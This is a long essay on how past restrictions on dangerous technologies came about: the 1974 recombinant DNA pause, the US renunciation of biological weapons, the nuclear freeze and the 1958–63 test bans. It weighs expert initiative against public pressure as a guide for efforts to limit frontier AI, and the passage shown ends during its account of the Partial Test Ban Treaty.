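# Public Pressure and Expert Initiative in Past Restrictions on Dangerous Technologies, and What They Suggest for Frontier AI

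## What counts as a restriction, and who can bring one about

A restriction on a technology is a pause, rule, ban or treaty that stops or limits its development or use while some people still want to pursue it. Societies have placed such limits on genetic engineering, on chemicals that thin the ozone layer and on several kinds of weapon. Some observers credit scientists and officials who already had a say in the decision, others credit mass movements, and others credit economic or military circumstances in which restraint required little sacrifice. This disagreement matters today because researchers and campaigners who want to halt or limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have to decide where to put their effort.

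Two events eight years apart show how differently restrictions can come about. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into that of another and to multiply the product, recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research. Many scientists objected, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers everywhere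 observed the pause.

On 12 June 1982 a crowd in New York demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but both governments went on building them. Time's *Throngs protest nuclear arms* reported 150,000 marchers, who then joined 350,000 more people in Central Park. The Nation's *Remembering June 12*, written 25 years later, estimated the crowd at about a million.

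Berg and his colleagues asked their own profession to postpone some experiments, several of which they might have done themselves, while the marchers asked two rival states to give up something that both thought essential to their defence. The requests were so different that the outcomes are weak grounds for concluding that letters from experts work and crowds do not.

### What a restriction binds, and who can undo it

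A voluntary pause binds only the people who agree to it, and any of them can end it by going back to work. The 1974 pause was a moratorium, which is a temporary halt, either voluntary or ordered. Its signatories wanted it to last until someone had assessed the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. A halt can also happen without a formal decision. In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops even though no law banned them. This is usually called a de facto moratorium, and it ends without a repeal when officials start approving crops again.

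Funding rules restrict research by attaching conditions to money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA work in 1976 and still describes them as "a term and condition of award" (NIH 2026). An institution that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines even to projects that private sponsors pay for (NIH 2002), but the guidelines do not cover a company with no NIH support.

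The agency that writes a funding rule can also rewrite it. In August 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency released a draft that will replace the guidelines once it is final. The draft would extend oversight to natural disease agents and toxins, stop covering genetically modified plants, and let a single member of an institution's biosafety committee approve some kinds of work. None of these changes requires a vote in Congress. Presidents can also act through funding. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly experiments that could make a disease agent more harmful. The ban rests on an executive order, which a later president could withdraw.

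A local law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whoever funds their work. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own rules, the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. A later council can repeal an ordinance, and a higher legislature can override it. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that federal bills might "put the cities and towns out of business", as Dahl reported in *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*.

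National law covers private firms throughout a country but not beyond its borders. The legislature can repeal it, courts can strike it down, and a government that dislikes it can neglect to enforce it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states usually need their own laws to apply it to companies and laboratories. Other states can stay out, and many arms-control and environmental treaties let a member leave after giving notice.

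Some official acts look like restrictions but bind nobody. The US House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains that such resolutions expressed the sense of Congress without the force of law. By that December, the campaigners were instead pressing Congress to cut off money for weapons tests if the Soviet Union also stopped testing.

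Legal weight is also a weak guide to durability, meaning how long a restriction keeps binding behaviour after public attention fades. The NIH guidelines are only a condition on grants, yet they have governed much American laboratory work for fifty years, while a state can leave some treaties within months.

### Public pressure, expert initiative and the cases in between

Public pressure means protests, petitions, boycotts, lawsuits, votes and local campaigns by people outside government, industry and the relevant profession. Expert or official initiative means action started by scientists, civil servants, political leaders or firms that already have access to decision-making. Experts sometimes act as an epistemic community, a network of specialists who advise governments on a problem and share a view of the problem and its remedy.

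The line roughly follows one that sociologists draw. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, define movements by their effort to mobilise ordinary citizens to overcome a lack of political power. They count lobbying and lawsuits as movement activity along with marches, and they leave out business and professional bodies such as the American Medical Association, whose members already have a voice. They also treat public opinion as separate from movements. In April 1982, 74 percent of Americans in one poll favoured a nuclear freeze that bound both sides and that each could verify. In the sense used here, voting for a freeze on a local ballot is pressure but answering a poll is not, even though politicians could take the result into account.

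Many actors have features of both groups. Professional campaign organisations, for example, employ lawyers and scientists and know how ministries work. They still count as public pressure as long as their influence depends on members, donors, publicity or the courts and no official has to consult them.

The nuclear freeze campaign began with an expert. Randall Forsberg had been an editor at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and was studying for a doctorate in arms control at MIT. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that in 1979 she told peace groups most Americans would support them if they asked both superpowers to stop the arms race, and the groups' leaders urged her to draft a proposal. According to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, her text attracted little notice until Massachusetts voters took it up in November 1980. The campaign counts as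 public pressure, even though an expert wrote its proposal, because she had no way to bring about a freeze from inside government.

Dissident scientists can exercise expert initiative or public pressure, depending on where they take their case. A biologist who argues on an NIH committee for tighter rules is using professional access, while one who bypasses colleagues and takes the same argument to a city council is appealing to the public. The latter happened in Cambridge in 1976, when a dispute over a laboratory that Harvard planned to build filled two council hearings. *Current Opinion* (1976), published in the magazine of the radical scientists' group Science for the People, reported that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments.

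Vellucci held office, so he was not an outsider. He fits reasonably well as an elite ally, meaning a person with official power or professional standing who takes up a movement's demand, though a mayor can also stir up a demand himself. His case also shows that allies can settle for less than they ask for. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, he fought for a ban on the research and then voted for the ordinance that permitted it.

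Firms can also support restrictions on their own products. DuPont, a leading maker of the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them before governments signed the ozone treaty of 1987. A firm's change of position counts as expert or official initiative because companies have access of their own, but a boycott or the prospect of selling a substitute may have prompted the change.

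### Four contributions

Several people may have helped cause a restriction by doing different jobs. Amenta and colleagues divide the making of a law into agenda setting, content, passage and implementation. The same division works for pauses and treaties, where the jobs are raising the issue, writing the content, forcing the decision and keeping the rule in force.

Raising the issue means getting people with power to treat a risk as something they must respond to. Trigger events, meaning accidents, discoveries or scandals that suddenly raise public attention, can contribute much to this, and so can protest. The research that Amenta and colleagues review finds protest most influential at this early stage. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, found this pattern in American state legislatures. Suffragists got lawmakers to take up bills on votes for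 women, but differences in the movement's tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill came to a vote. They propose that the rules grow stricter at each stage and a legislator's support has more serious consequences, so legislators who were sympathetic earlier may withdraw their support.

Writing the content of a restriction means deciding exactly which experiments or chemicals must stop, which usually favours specialists. Mass movements can be bad at it. Amenta and colleagues describe the Townsend Plan, an American pension campaign of the 1930s that quickly gained almost a million members by calling for $200 a month for the elderly. The campaign could not present coherent testimony to Congress, and opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against the more modest bill it was sponsoring. But lay people can write rules if they are given time and evidence. In Cambridge, a citizen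 review board heard 75 hours of testimony before recommending limits slightly stricter than NIH's, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* records that almost all of its recommendations became law.

Forcing the decision means making delay worse than action for whoever holds the power to decide. Scientists who control the work can stop it themselves. Outsiders need a means of pressure, such as a lawsuit, a referendum or a credible threat at the next election. Amenta and colleagues argue that politicians fear losing office far more than they fear protesters occupying their offices.

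Maintaining the rule is slower and less visible, and it seldom draws crowds. It takes inspectors, committees, budgets and people willing to go to court when enforcement weakens.

### Measuring an actor's effect

An actor may have been present at all four stages and still have changed nothing. The counterfactual effect of a cause is the chance of an outcome with that cause minus the chance without it. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that a government would ban a chemical without protests, and protests raised it to 50 percent. The effect of the protests was 20 percentage points, even if the ban then passed, because an event that happened need not have been certain beforehand. Crediting the protests with 70 points would wrongly assume that they had raised the chance to 100 percent.

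By the same arithmetic, one campaign can have more influence than another but succeed less often. A campaign that raises the chance of a ban from 5 to 25 percent also adds 20 points but will still fail three times in four, while one that raises the chance from 90 to 95 percent adds only 5 points and will nearly always appear to have won.

The effect of one cause can also depend on another. If a ban has a 60 percent chance with both scientists' warnings and protests, but a 10 percent chance with only one or neither, then removing either one lowers the chance by 50 points. The two effects add up to 100 points even though the whole rise was only 50, so there is no sensible way to split the credit between scientists and protesters.

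Real estimates are much rougher than these figures because nobody can rerun history without the protest. Those estimates are based on timing, records of what decision-makers feared at the time, and comparisons with places where the cause was missing.

### Why studying only successes misleads

A researcher who looks only at restrictions that came about will miss that last kind of evidence. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrated the problem using research on economic growth. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, where growth was unusually high, repression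 seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. When she added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, many of which had also repressed their workers, the figure fell to 7 percent and the slope turned slightly negative. She cautioned that so simple a test could not disprove the original idea.

The same error can occur in studying technology. Suppose protests came before eight of ten restrictions, but also met 72 of 90 technologies that nobody restricted. The restriction rate is then 10 percent both for technologies that drew protest (8 of 80) and for those that didn't (2 of 20). The eight protests seem impressive only if the unrestricted technologies are left out.

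Research on movements has a version of this bias. Amenta and colleagues examined articles covering 54 movements or movement organisations and found that the literature focuses heavily on the largest American ones. For the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses reported weak influence or none. For the rest, 13 of 30 reported weak, absent or negative influence. Accounts of experts probably have the same bias, since historians have little to write about when scientists make an appeal and their colleagues ignore it.

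A different bias makes restriction look rarer than it has been. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), points out that people remember failures of arms control and forget weapons that were never built. For example, states considered or began somewhere between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology was never workable. However, many of the forgotten cases resulted from cost or bureaucratic infighting and involved little or no public pressure.

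How much selection bias distorts the findings depends on the question. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* traces many disputes about it to disagreement over what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. The nuclear freeze campaign, for example, failed if the outcome is a freeze, but may have partly succeeded if the outcome is any later limit on nuclear arms. Comparing it with three cases in which a halt or a treaty did take hold gives some of the variation that a list of successes lacks, though four famous cases cannot show how often public pressure or expert initiative works in general.

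| Case | Date | First mover | Form of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Molecular biologists | Voluntary pause, then funding rules |
| Ozone layer | 1987 | Atmospheric chemists | Treaty |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Late 1990s | Campaign groups | De facto moratorium on approvals |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980–84 | Peace groups and an arms-control researcher | None binding; a House resolution |

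## The view that experts and officials produce restrictions

Scientists acted first on both recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, and restrictions followed in both cases. People who think this is the usual pattern argue that the public rarely notices an obscure technical danger in time, so leaders depend on the few people who understand it. The political scientist Peter Haas gave this view its best-known form in *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject. He set out how experts could change what governments want.

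### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project that uses their skills. Economists as a whole do not qualify, because they share methods but not goals, though a school of economists working for the same policies might. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their account of the problem, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying.

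The process begins with uncertainty. Politicians usually ask who would gain from a policy and who would support them, but with an unfamiliar technical problem they may not know which outcome is in their own interest, or their country's. Even then, they often carry on as before until a crisis or a failed policy makes them seek advice. Sometimes newspaper reports of the experts' own findings cause the shock. Leaders then need an account of how some physical or social process works, which they cannot get by guessing at other states' intentions.

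Experts then interpret the problem. They explain its causes, predict who would win or lose from each response, and rule out some options as unworkable, which narrows the choice before politicians decide. They can also persuade a government that it has misjudged its own interests. Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts only to justify a decision or to have someone to blame later, but he argues that such advisers may still move policy in a direction the leader did not intend.

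Finally, members of the network take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees and international secretariats, where they write background papers and brief diplomats, and they remain there after the crisis has passed. This part of Haas's theory, which he calls institutionalisation, explains why cooperation can continue after the powerful states that first pressed for it can no longer compel it. In his study of the ozone treaty, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he credits such a network with affecting the timing and strictness of the controls.

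The theory gives politics a large role. Haas writes that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far experts get their way, and that earlier studies of American science policy had found that experts had little influence, and only briefly. When experts disagreed, politicians tended to settle the matter on political grounds. Agreement among experts did not guarantee cooperation either. Specialists on international commodity trade agreed that cooperation would not bring joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

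To show that a network mattered, Haas recommends tracing what its members believed and did, working out which outcomes they prevented, and comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, and only single cases. That leaves the theory open to the selection problem that Geddes described.

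### What experts can do that crowds cannot

One argument for experts is that they can act before anyone has been hurt and can write rules that work. Mass movements usually form around a visible hazard, but the biologists who called for the 1974 pause had only a potential one. When diplomats negotiated a later ban on chemical weapons, they had to settle what inspectors could see and sample inside a private factory. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Monsanto and DuPont released two employees to help because the diplomats knew little chemistry.

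Supporters of this view also think experts are better at dealing with rival states. A leader who makes concessions under public pressure may look weak, while specialists can try out ideas with their counterparts without committing anyone. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American network of experts with a key role in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control. Its several factions shared only some common ground against their rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to have an effect.

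### How the United States gave up biological weapons

The United States' renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, after 25 years of work on them, is probably the best example for this view. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Army's stockpile included anthrax and tularemia bacteria, three microbes meant to incapacitate, and two toxins, and workers had already loaded large volumes into bomblets and spray tanks.

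Meselson learned about the programme in 1963, when the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him for the summer. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, which he knew nothing about, and he asked to study biological weapons instead. In Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he described a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. He asked why it made anthrax, and his guide replied that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to get rid of them, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons, most countries could not, and it had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap alternative. This is interpretation in Haas's sense, because Meselson explained why a supposed advantage of the weapon harmed the country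 developing it.

Meselson planned his campaign as he would a laboratory experiment. Only the president could stop the biological weapons programme, and a president would hesitate to act against the advice of his senior officials, so Meselson set out to persuade those officials first. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had been the Harvard dean who hired him. Bundy promised to keep biological weapons out of the war plans, but development continued. In 1967 Meselson co-wrote a letter asking President Lyndon Johnson to review the policy and not to use chemical or biological weapons in Vietnam. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) reports that 5,000 other scientists signed it, but the programme outlasted Johnson's presidency.

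Meselson's chance came when Richard Nixon won the presidency and chose Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor whom Meselson knew, as national security adviser. In 1969 the White House began a review that lasted about six months and involved every relevant agency. National Security Council staff wrote in their summary that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) noted that infected soldiers would not fall ill for some time, which limited biological weapons' use on a battlefield, but that small amounts could infect people over hundreds of square miles.

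Meselson (2010) told the historian Niall Ferguson in an email that Kissinger made every agency argue for and against each option, whatever its own preference. This kept the agencies from settling the issue among themselves before it reached the president. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the stocks and limited research to defence. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council also told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately.

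Nixon had not dealt with toxins, which are poisons made by living things that chemists can sometimes synthesise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them and the State Department wanted to give them up. A compromise would have allowed toxins made by chemists but banned the same ones made by bacteria. Meselson wrote a paper for Kissinger in favour of giving up all toxins, and in February 1970 Nixon did so. By Meselson's account, Kissinger said the paper had decided the matter, particularly its passage on the president's credibility. Meselson had built that passage around a Washington Post editorial's question of how Nixon could "renounce typhoid only to embrace botulism". If Meselson is right, this is the clearest sign of his influence in the whole episode, though Nixon acted to avoid looking foolish in public.

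It is hard to say how much of the outcome Meselson caused. According to Harvard Magazine, Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, called him more responsible for the later treaty than anyone else in the world. In his email, Meselson placed himself "on the periphery" and gave Kissinger much of the credit. In later interviews, he described a warm friendship with Kissinger that began over lunches at Harvard. But in November 1969, Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger regretting that the New York Times had called them close friends and neighbours. He said he would have been glad if it were true, but he did not even know where Kissinger had lived. His recollections fifty years later may therefore overstate his access, although nobody disputes that he wrote papers for the White House.

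### Military indifference and public alarm

Another cause was that the armed services had little use for the weapons. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Meselson explained that the Air Force could not calculate how many planes an attack would need, the Army feared infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted to keep its ships clean. The programme's main supporters were the people developing the weapons and their friends in Congress. Hardly any officer who worked on the weapons rose above colonel, so there were few if any generals to defend them.

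The weapons' low military value can explain why nobody fought hard for them in 1969, which made the decision easy for Nixon. But it doesn't explain why he took the trouble to abolish them, since the developers had kept getting money despite what Meselson describes as a long-standing lack of interest from the services.

The other cause was public alarm, mostly about chemical weapons. The Congressional Record for 1969 describes the deaths of more than 6,000 sheep in Utah the year before, after a plane released nerve gas near a test site, and an Army plan to send 27,000 tons of poison gas containers across the country by rail. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, notes that Representative Richard McCarthy saw an NBC programme on chemical weapons in February 1969 and realised how little Congress had known. He became the leading critic of these weapons in the House. A nerve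 gas leak on Okinawa that summer led to mass demonstrations there. Cascade PBS's *How Umatilla chemical weapons changed NW history* (2011) describes intense protests in Oregon and Washington against a plan to move the Okinawa stocks to Oregon.

Congress responded before Nixon did. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62* (1969) shows the Senate voting 91–0 on 11 August for controls on chemical and biological agents. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), the resulting law restricted their transport, open-air testing and disposal. It took effect on 19 November, six days before Nixon's announcement.

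The timing suggests that public alarm helped to raise the issue, since the White House review began a few months after the NBC broadcast. Public alarm explains the content of the decision much less well. Protesters objected mainly to nerve gas, yet the United States kept its chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first, and destroyed its biological weapons, which had drawn far less protest. If protest had determined the outcome, the reverse would have been more likely.

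Experts had also helped create the public attention. Meselson went to Howard Simons, the managing editor of the Washington Post, who listed about thirty science journalists who needed a story every week. Meselson contacted them, and newspapers across the country published articles that mostly reflected his views. He also debated the weapons' developers in public, after studying their subject until he could sound better informed than they were. His campaign depended on access to officials, but he did not think access was enough.

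### A treaty without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a British draft. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the draft also banned their production and possession. British officials could draw on their own specialists, among them Julian Robinson of the University of Sussex. Nixon supported the draft when he announced the American renunciation of biological weapons, and after negotiations with the Soviet Union the convention opened for signature in 1972.

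The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of routine inspections. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that between 66 and 300 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a secret weapons programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed that the Soviet Union had gone on developing biological weapons in breach of the convention.

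American officials saw little military value in biological weapons, which made the weapons easy to renounce and probably made a weak treaty acceptable. The United States had already decided to disarm, so Soviet cheating would not leave it without a weapon it had planned to use. American officials were more careful with chemical weapons. The threat of gas forces an army to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows it down, and Meselson himself thought the United States should keep its chemical weapons until the Soviet Union gave up its own. The later chemical treaty made inspections compulsory. Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons more highly than the Americans did, and the convention did little to restrain them. The experts who had persuaded the American government to give up biological weapons had no comparable influence on the Soviet government.

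### Self-interest and the lack of defenders

Critics of rule by experts point out that experts have interests of their own. Funding and the prospect of promotion affect which questions they study, and a profession that sets its own limits may choose limits that suit it. Critics also made this last complaint about the biologists who regulated recombinant DNA. In the biological weapons case, there were experts on both sides, since the scientists at Fort Detrick knew the subject well and some of them pushed hard to continue. Haas replies that social influences do not corrupt every expert equally, and that open argument can reduce the distortion over time. He cites atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stuck to their findings against their company's immediate economic interests. Their example shows that experts can resist self-interest, but not how often they do. Meselson was in an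 easier position, because ending the weapons programme did not require him to give up any of his own research.

Critics also object on democratic grounds, as Haas acknowledges, because they fear that handing decisions to specialists shuts the public out. The weapons programme illustrates their concern. For years a small group of officials and scientists ran it so secretly that a member of Congress learned about it from television. Meselson's campaign corrected the policy, but he started with a security clearance and friends in high office, which few citizens have.

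Restrictions that officials arrange quietly may also lack defenders later. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson describes the failure of talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons convention. The American drug makers' association opposed factory visits because it assumed they would harm its members. Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, later told Meselson that he would have welcomed verification and that the association had never asked him. By then the United States had left the talks and they had collapsed. An organised public might have made it harder for the United States to withdraw, though large protests over an inspection protocol seem unlikely.

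Defenders of the expert view can answer that the American renunciation lasted without a mass movement behind it. Nixon's order led the government to destroy the stockpile and convert part of Fort Detrick to cancer research, so a later president who wanted the weapons would have had to rebuild much of the programme. Specialists also kept watch on the subject. Meselson and Robinson founded the Harvard Sussex Program, whose quarterly journal followed the chemical weapons talks and connected experts in different countries. The journal continued for years after governments agreed the chemical treaty.

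## The view that public pressure produces restrictions

People who credit public pressure argue that leaders seldom limit a technology they find useful, however sound the experts' case, until doing nothing would hurt them more politically than acting. The historian Lawrence Wittner makes this argument at length in his work on the movement against nuclear weapons. People who hold this view regard cases like Nixon's as exceptions, because his armed services hardly wanted the weapons he gave up.

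### Wittner's history of nuclear restraint

In *The Power of Protest*, Wittner (2004) asks why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and why most nuclear-armed states have accepted limits on them. He doubts that leaders would have shown this restraint unprompted, and compares a history of it that omits the disarmament movement to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, took office with no interest in arms control and declared that nuclear weapons should "be used exactly as you would use a bullet". When some of his officials later wanted more freedom to use these weapons, he answered that this would raise "serious political problems" because of world opinion.

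*Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner, 2009) describes three waves of protest: one after Hiroshima, one that opposed weapons tests and peaked in the early 1960s, and one around 1980 that included the freeze campaign. Governments took more interest in arms control after each wave, but after the first they soon abandoned it because of the growing Cold War.

According to the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Wittner, public opinion took some options away from leaders and forced some policies on them. His evidence that it took options away is more direct. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that no president could have hoped for the country's support after using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Nixon recalled bitterly that using them would have caused an uproar at home and abroad. Neither man had much reason to flatter protesters,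 though both may have found public opinion a convenient explanation for not using weapons that also had military drawbacks.

Wittner has a stake in the argument. He told Waging Nonviolence (2017) that he was co-chair of the national board of Peace Action, a disarmament group descended from two of the organisations he credits. He chose which officials' words to quote, though his stake doesn't make those words any less genuine.

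### How pressure reaches the people who decide

Protest can move a risk up a government's agenda. Ministers and legislators attend to only a few problems at once, and an obscure hazard will usually get less attention than a strike or a budget. Amenta and colleagues' review and King and colleagues' suffrage study both found that movements have the most influence early on, when governments are deciding which issues to take up. If weapons policy is like suffrage in this respect, protest should do more to get a test ban discussed than to determine what it forbids.

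Pressure also changes what politicians expect to lose at the next election. A poll can show that most people favour a limit without showing whether any of them would change their vote over it. People who march or write letters have made an effort, so politicians have more reason to fear losing their votes. Public opinion should therefore matter most when it is lopsided and visibly strong, and little when voters agree with the campaigners but care more about other issues.

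When a company makes the technology, its customers may get results faster by boycotting it. If sales fall, the firm may drop the product before any law requires it to. It then has less reason to fight a ban and may want one that binds its competitors. Nobody can boycott a nuclear test, but governments need workers much as companies need customers, and miners in Kazakhstan used that dependence to oppose testing.

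Officials who already want a limit can cite protest when arguing with their colleagues. An adviser who fails to convince colleagues that a weapon is dangerous may still convince them that it will lose them votes. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought the United States could not resist the "popular and diplomatic pressure" for arms limits without losing the goodwill of its allies and the support of many Americans. He could treat that pressure as a reason to negotiate whether or not he agreed with the protesters.

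Pressure can also divide leaders who would otherwise act together. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter planned to station neutron bombs in Western Europe. These bombs kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings. Carter needed the consent of European governments, whose voters included protesters who could not vote in the United States. According to Wittner's interview with Waging Nonviolence, the protests in Europe made those governments unwilling to back the plan, and Carter cancelled it because he did not want to take the blame alone.

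Public fear does not reliably lead to restrictions. Wittner thinks fear has probably mobilised more people against nuclear weapons than anything else, but he warns that it can also silence people. Supporters of the weapons can also argue that a dangerous world calls for a stronger deterrent.

### Fallout and the halt of 1958

On 1 March 1954, in a test called Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that more than seven dozen islanders received doses comparable to those of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Women in Japan began a petition against nuclear weapons, and according to the editor's introduction to Wittner's essay, 32 million people eventually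 signed it, more than a third of Japan's population.

Nuclear tests were already exposing people to radiation, while nuclear war was only a possibility. The chemist Linus Pauling estimated that a million people would die from fallout unless the tests stopped. In the United States, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned against testing. In 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt, and the United States and Britain then joined it. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil", but that "people have been brought to believe that it is!"

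Eisenhower's complaint is good evidence that public opinion influenced him, since he stopped tests he still thought were justified. But Wittner himself writes that the American government could no longer resist once the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Protest probably made the Soviet halt much more embarrassing for Eisenhower. Experts also contributed. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban. Immediately afterwards, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

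### What the baby teeth could have shown by 1963

The best-known American evidence about fallout came from children's teeth. The body absorbs strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, as if it were calcium, and deposits it in growing bones and teeth. In December 1958 the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information and scientists at Washington University began asking parents for milk teeth. Schools, churches and scout groups helped collect them, and each child received a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The collection eventually reached 320,000 teeth.

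Researchers sorted the teeth by type, by the child's place and date of birth, and by whether the child had been bottle-fed. Birth dates mattered because most of the strontium enters a milk tooth late in pregnancy and in early infancy. A chemist then measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium in each group. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published its first results in 1961 in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which drew on 20,439 teeth. The incisors of bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The incisors of bottle-fed children born in late 1954 contained 0.588, just over three times as much. A 1963 paper reported a sevenfold rise between children born in 1951 and those born in 1957.

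Later accounts often give a much larger number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, for example, gives a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. But the children born in 1963 had not yet shed their milk teeth when the Senate debated the test ban that summer. Alvarez and Mangano trace the estimate for those births, a rise of 20 to 80 times, to a 1969 paper. In 1963, politicians could have learned from the survey of at most a sevenfold rise. The survey also cannot have influenced the 1958 halt, which was already under way when the collection of teeth began.

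### Kennedy and the treaty

Fallout became a public issue again when the halt in testing ended in 1961. A new group, Women Strike for Peace, joined SANE in demanding an end to the tests. That November, according to National Security Council minutes quoted by Wittner, John F. Kennedy doubted that the United States could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". But the United States resumed atmospheric tests in the Pacific in April 1962, and in July it set off several small devices above ground in Nevada. Protest had made testing more awkward politically, but Kennedy evidently worried more about falling behind the Soviet Union.

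Campaigners also helped in ways that had little to do with votes. Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, to use a meeting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to make a treaty easier to reach. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, received the tooth survey's results and discussed them with the president. In July 1963 Kennedy spoke publicly of children with cancer in their bones. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* says that the outcry over children influenced Kennedy, but that he was already seeking a ban.

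In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Before the US Senate voted on it, Eric Reiss, a doctor and Louise's husband, testified about how fallout builds up in the human body. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped to organise the opposition to testing, recalled that parents sent the Senate a flood of letters. He thought senators were impressed because the writers could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous. But Commoner was judging his own campaign, and the Senate approved the treaty by such a wide margin that it might have passed with far fewer letters.

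Wiesner gave SANE and Women Strike for Peace the major credit for the treaty, and Bundy wrote that it "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Their views carry weight because both men worked in Kennedy's White House. But the treaty has at least three other explanations.

### The missile crisis, detection and proliferation

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and the encyclopedia article *Arms Control* describes Khrushchev's government as sobered by it. The crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than protest does, because talks had gone on since 1958 and then succeeded within ten months of the crisis. Khrushchev also did not have to worry about losing an election. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, summarizes his argument that movements working across borders influenced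 Soviet policy, including Khrushchev's approach to the test ban. But the review presents the people pressing for peace as scientists, who had to rely on persuasion.

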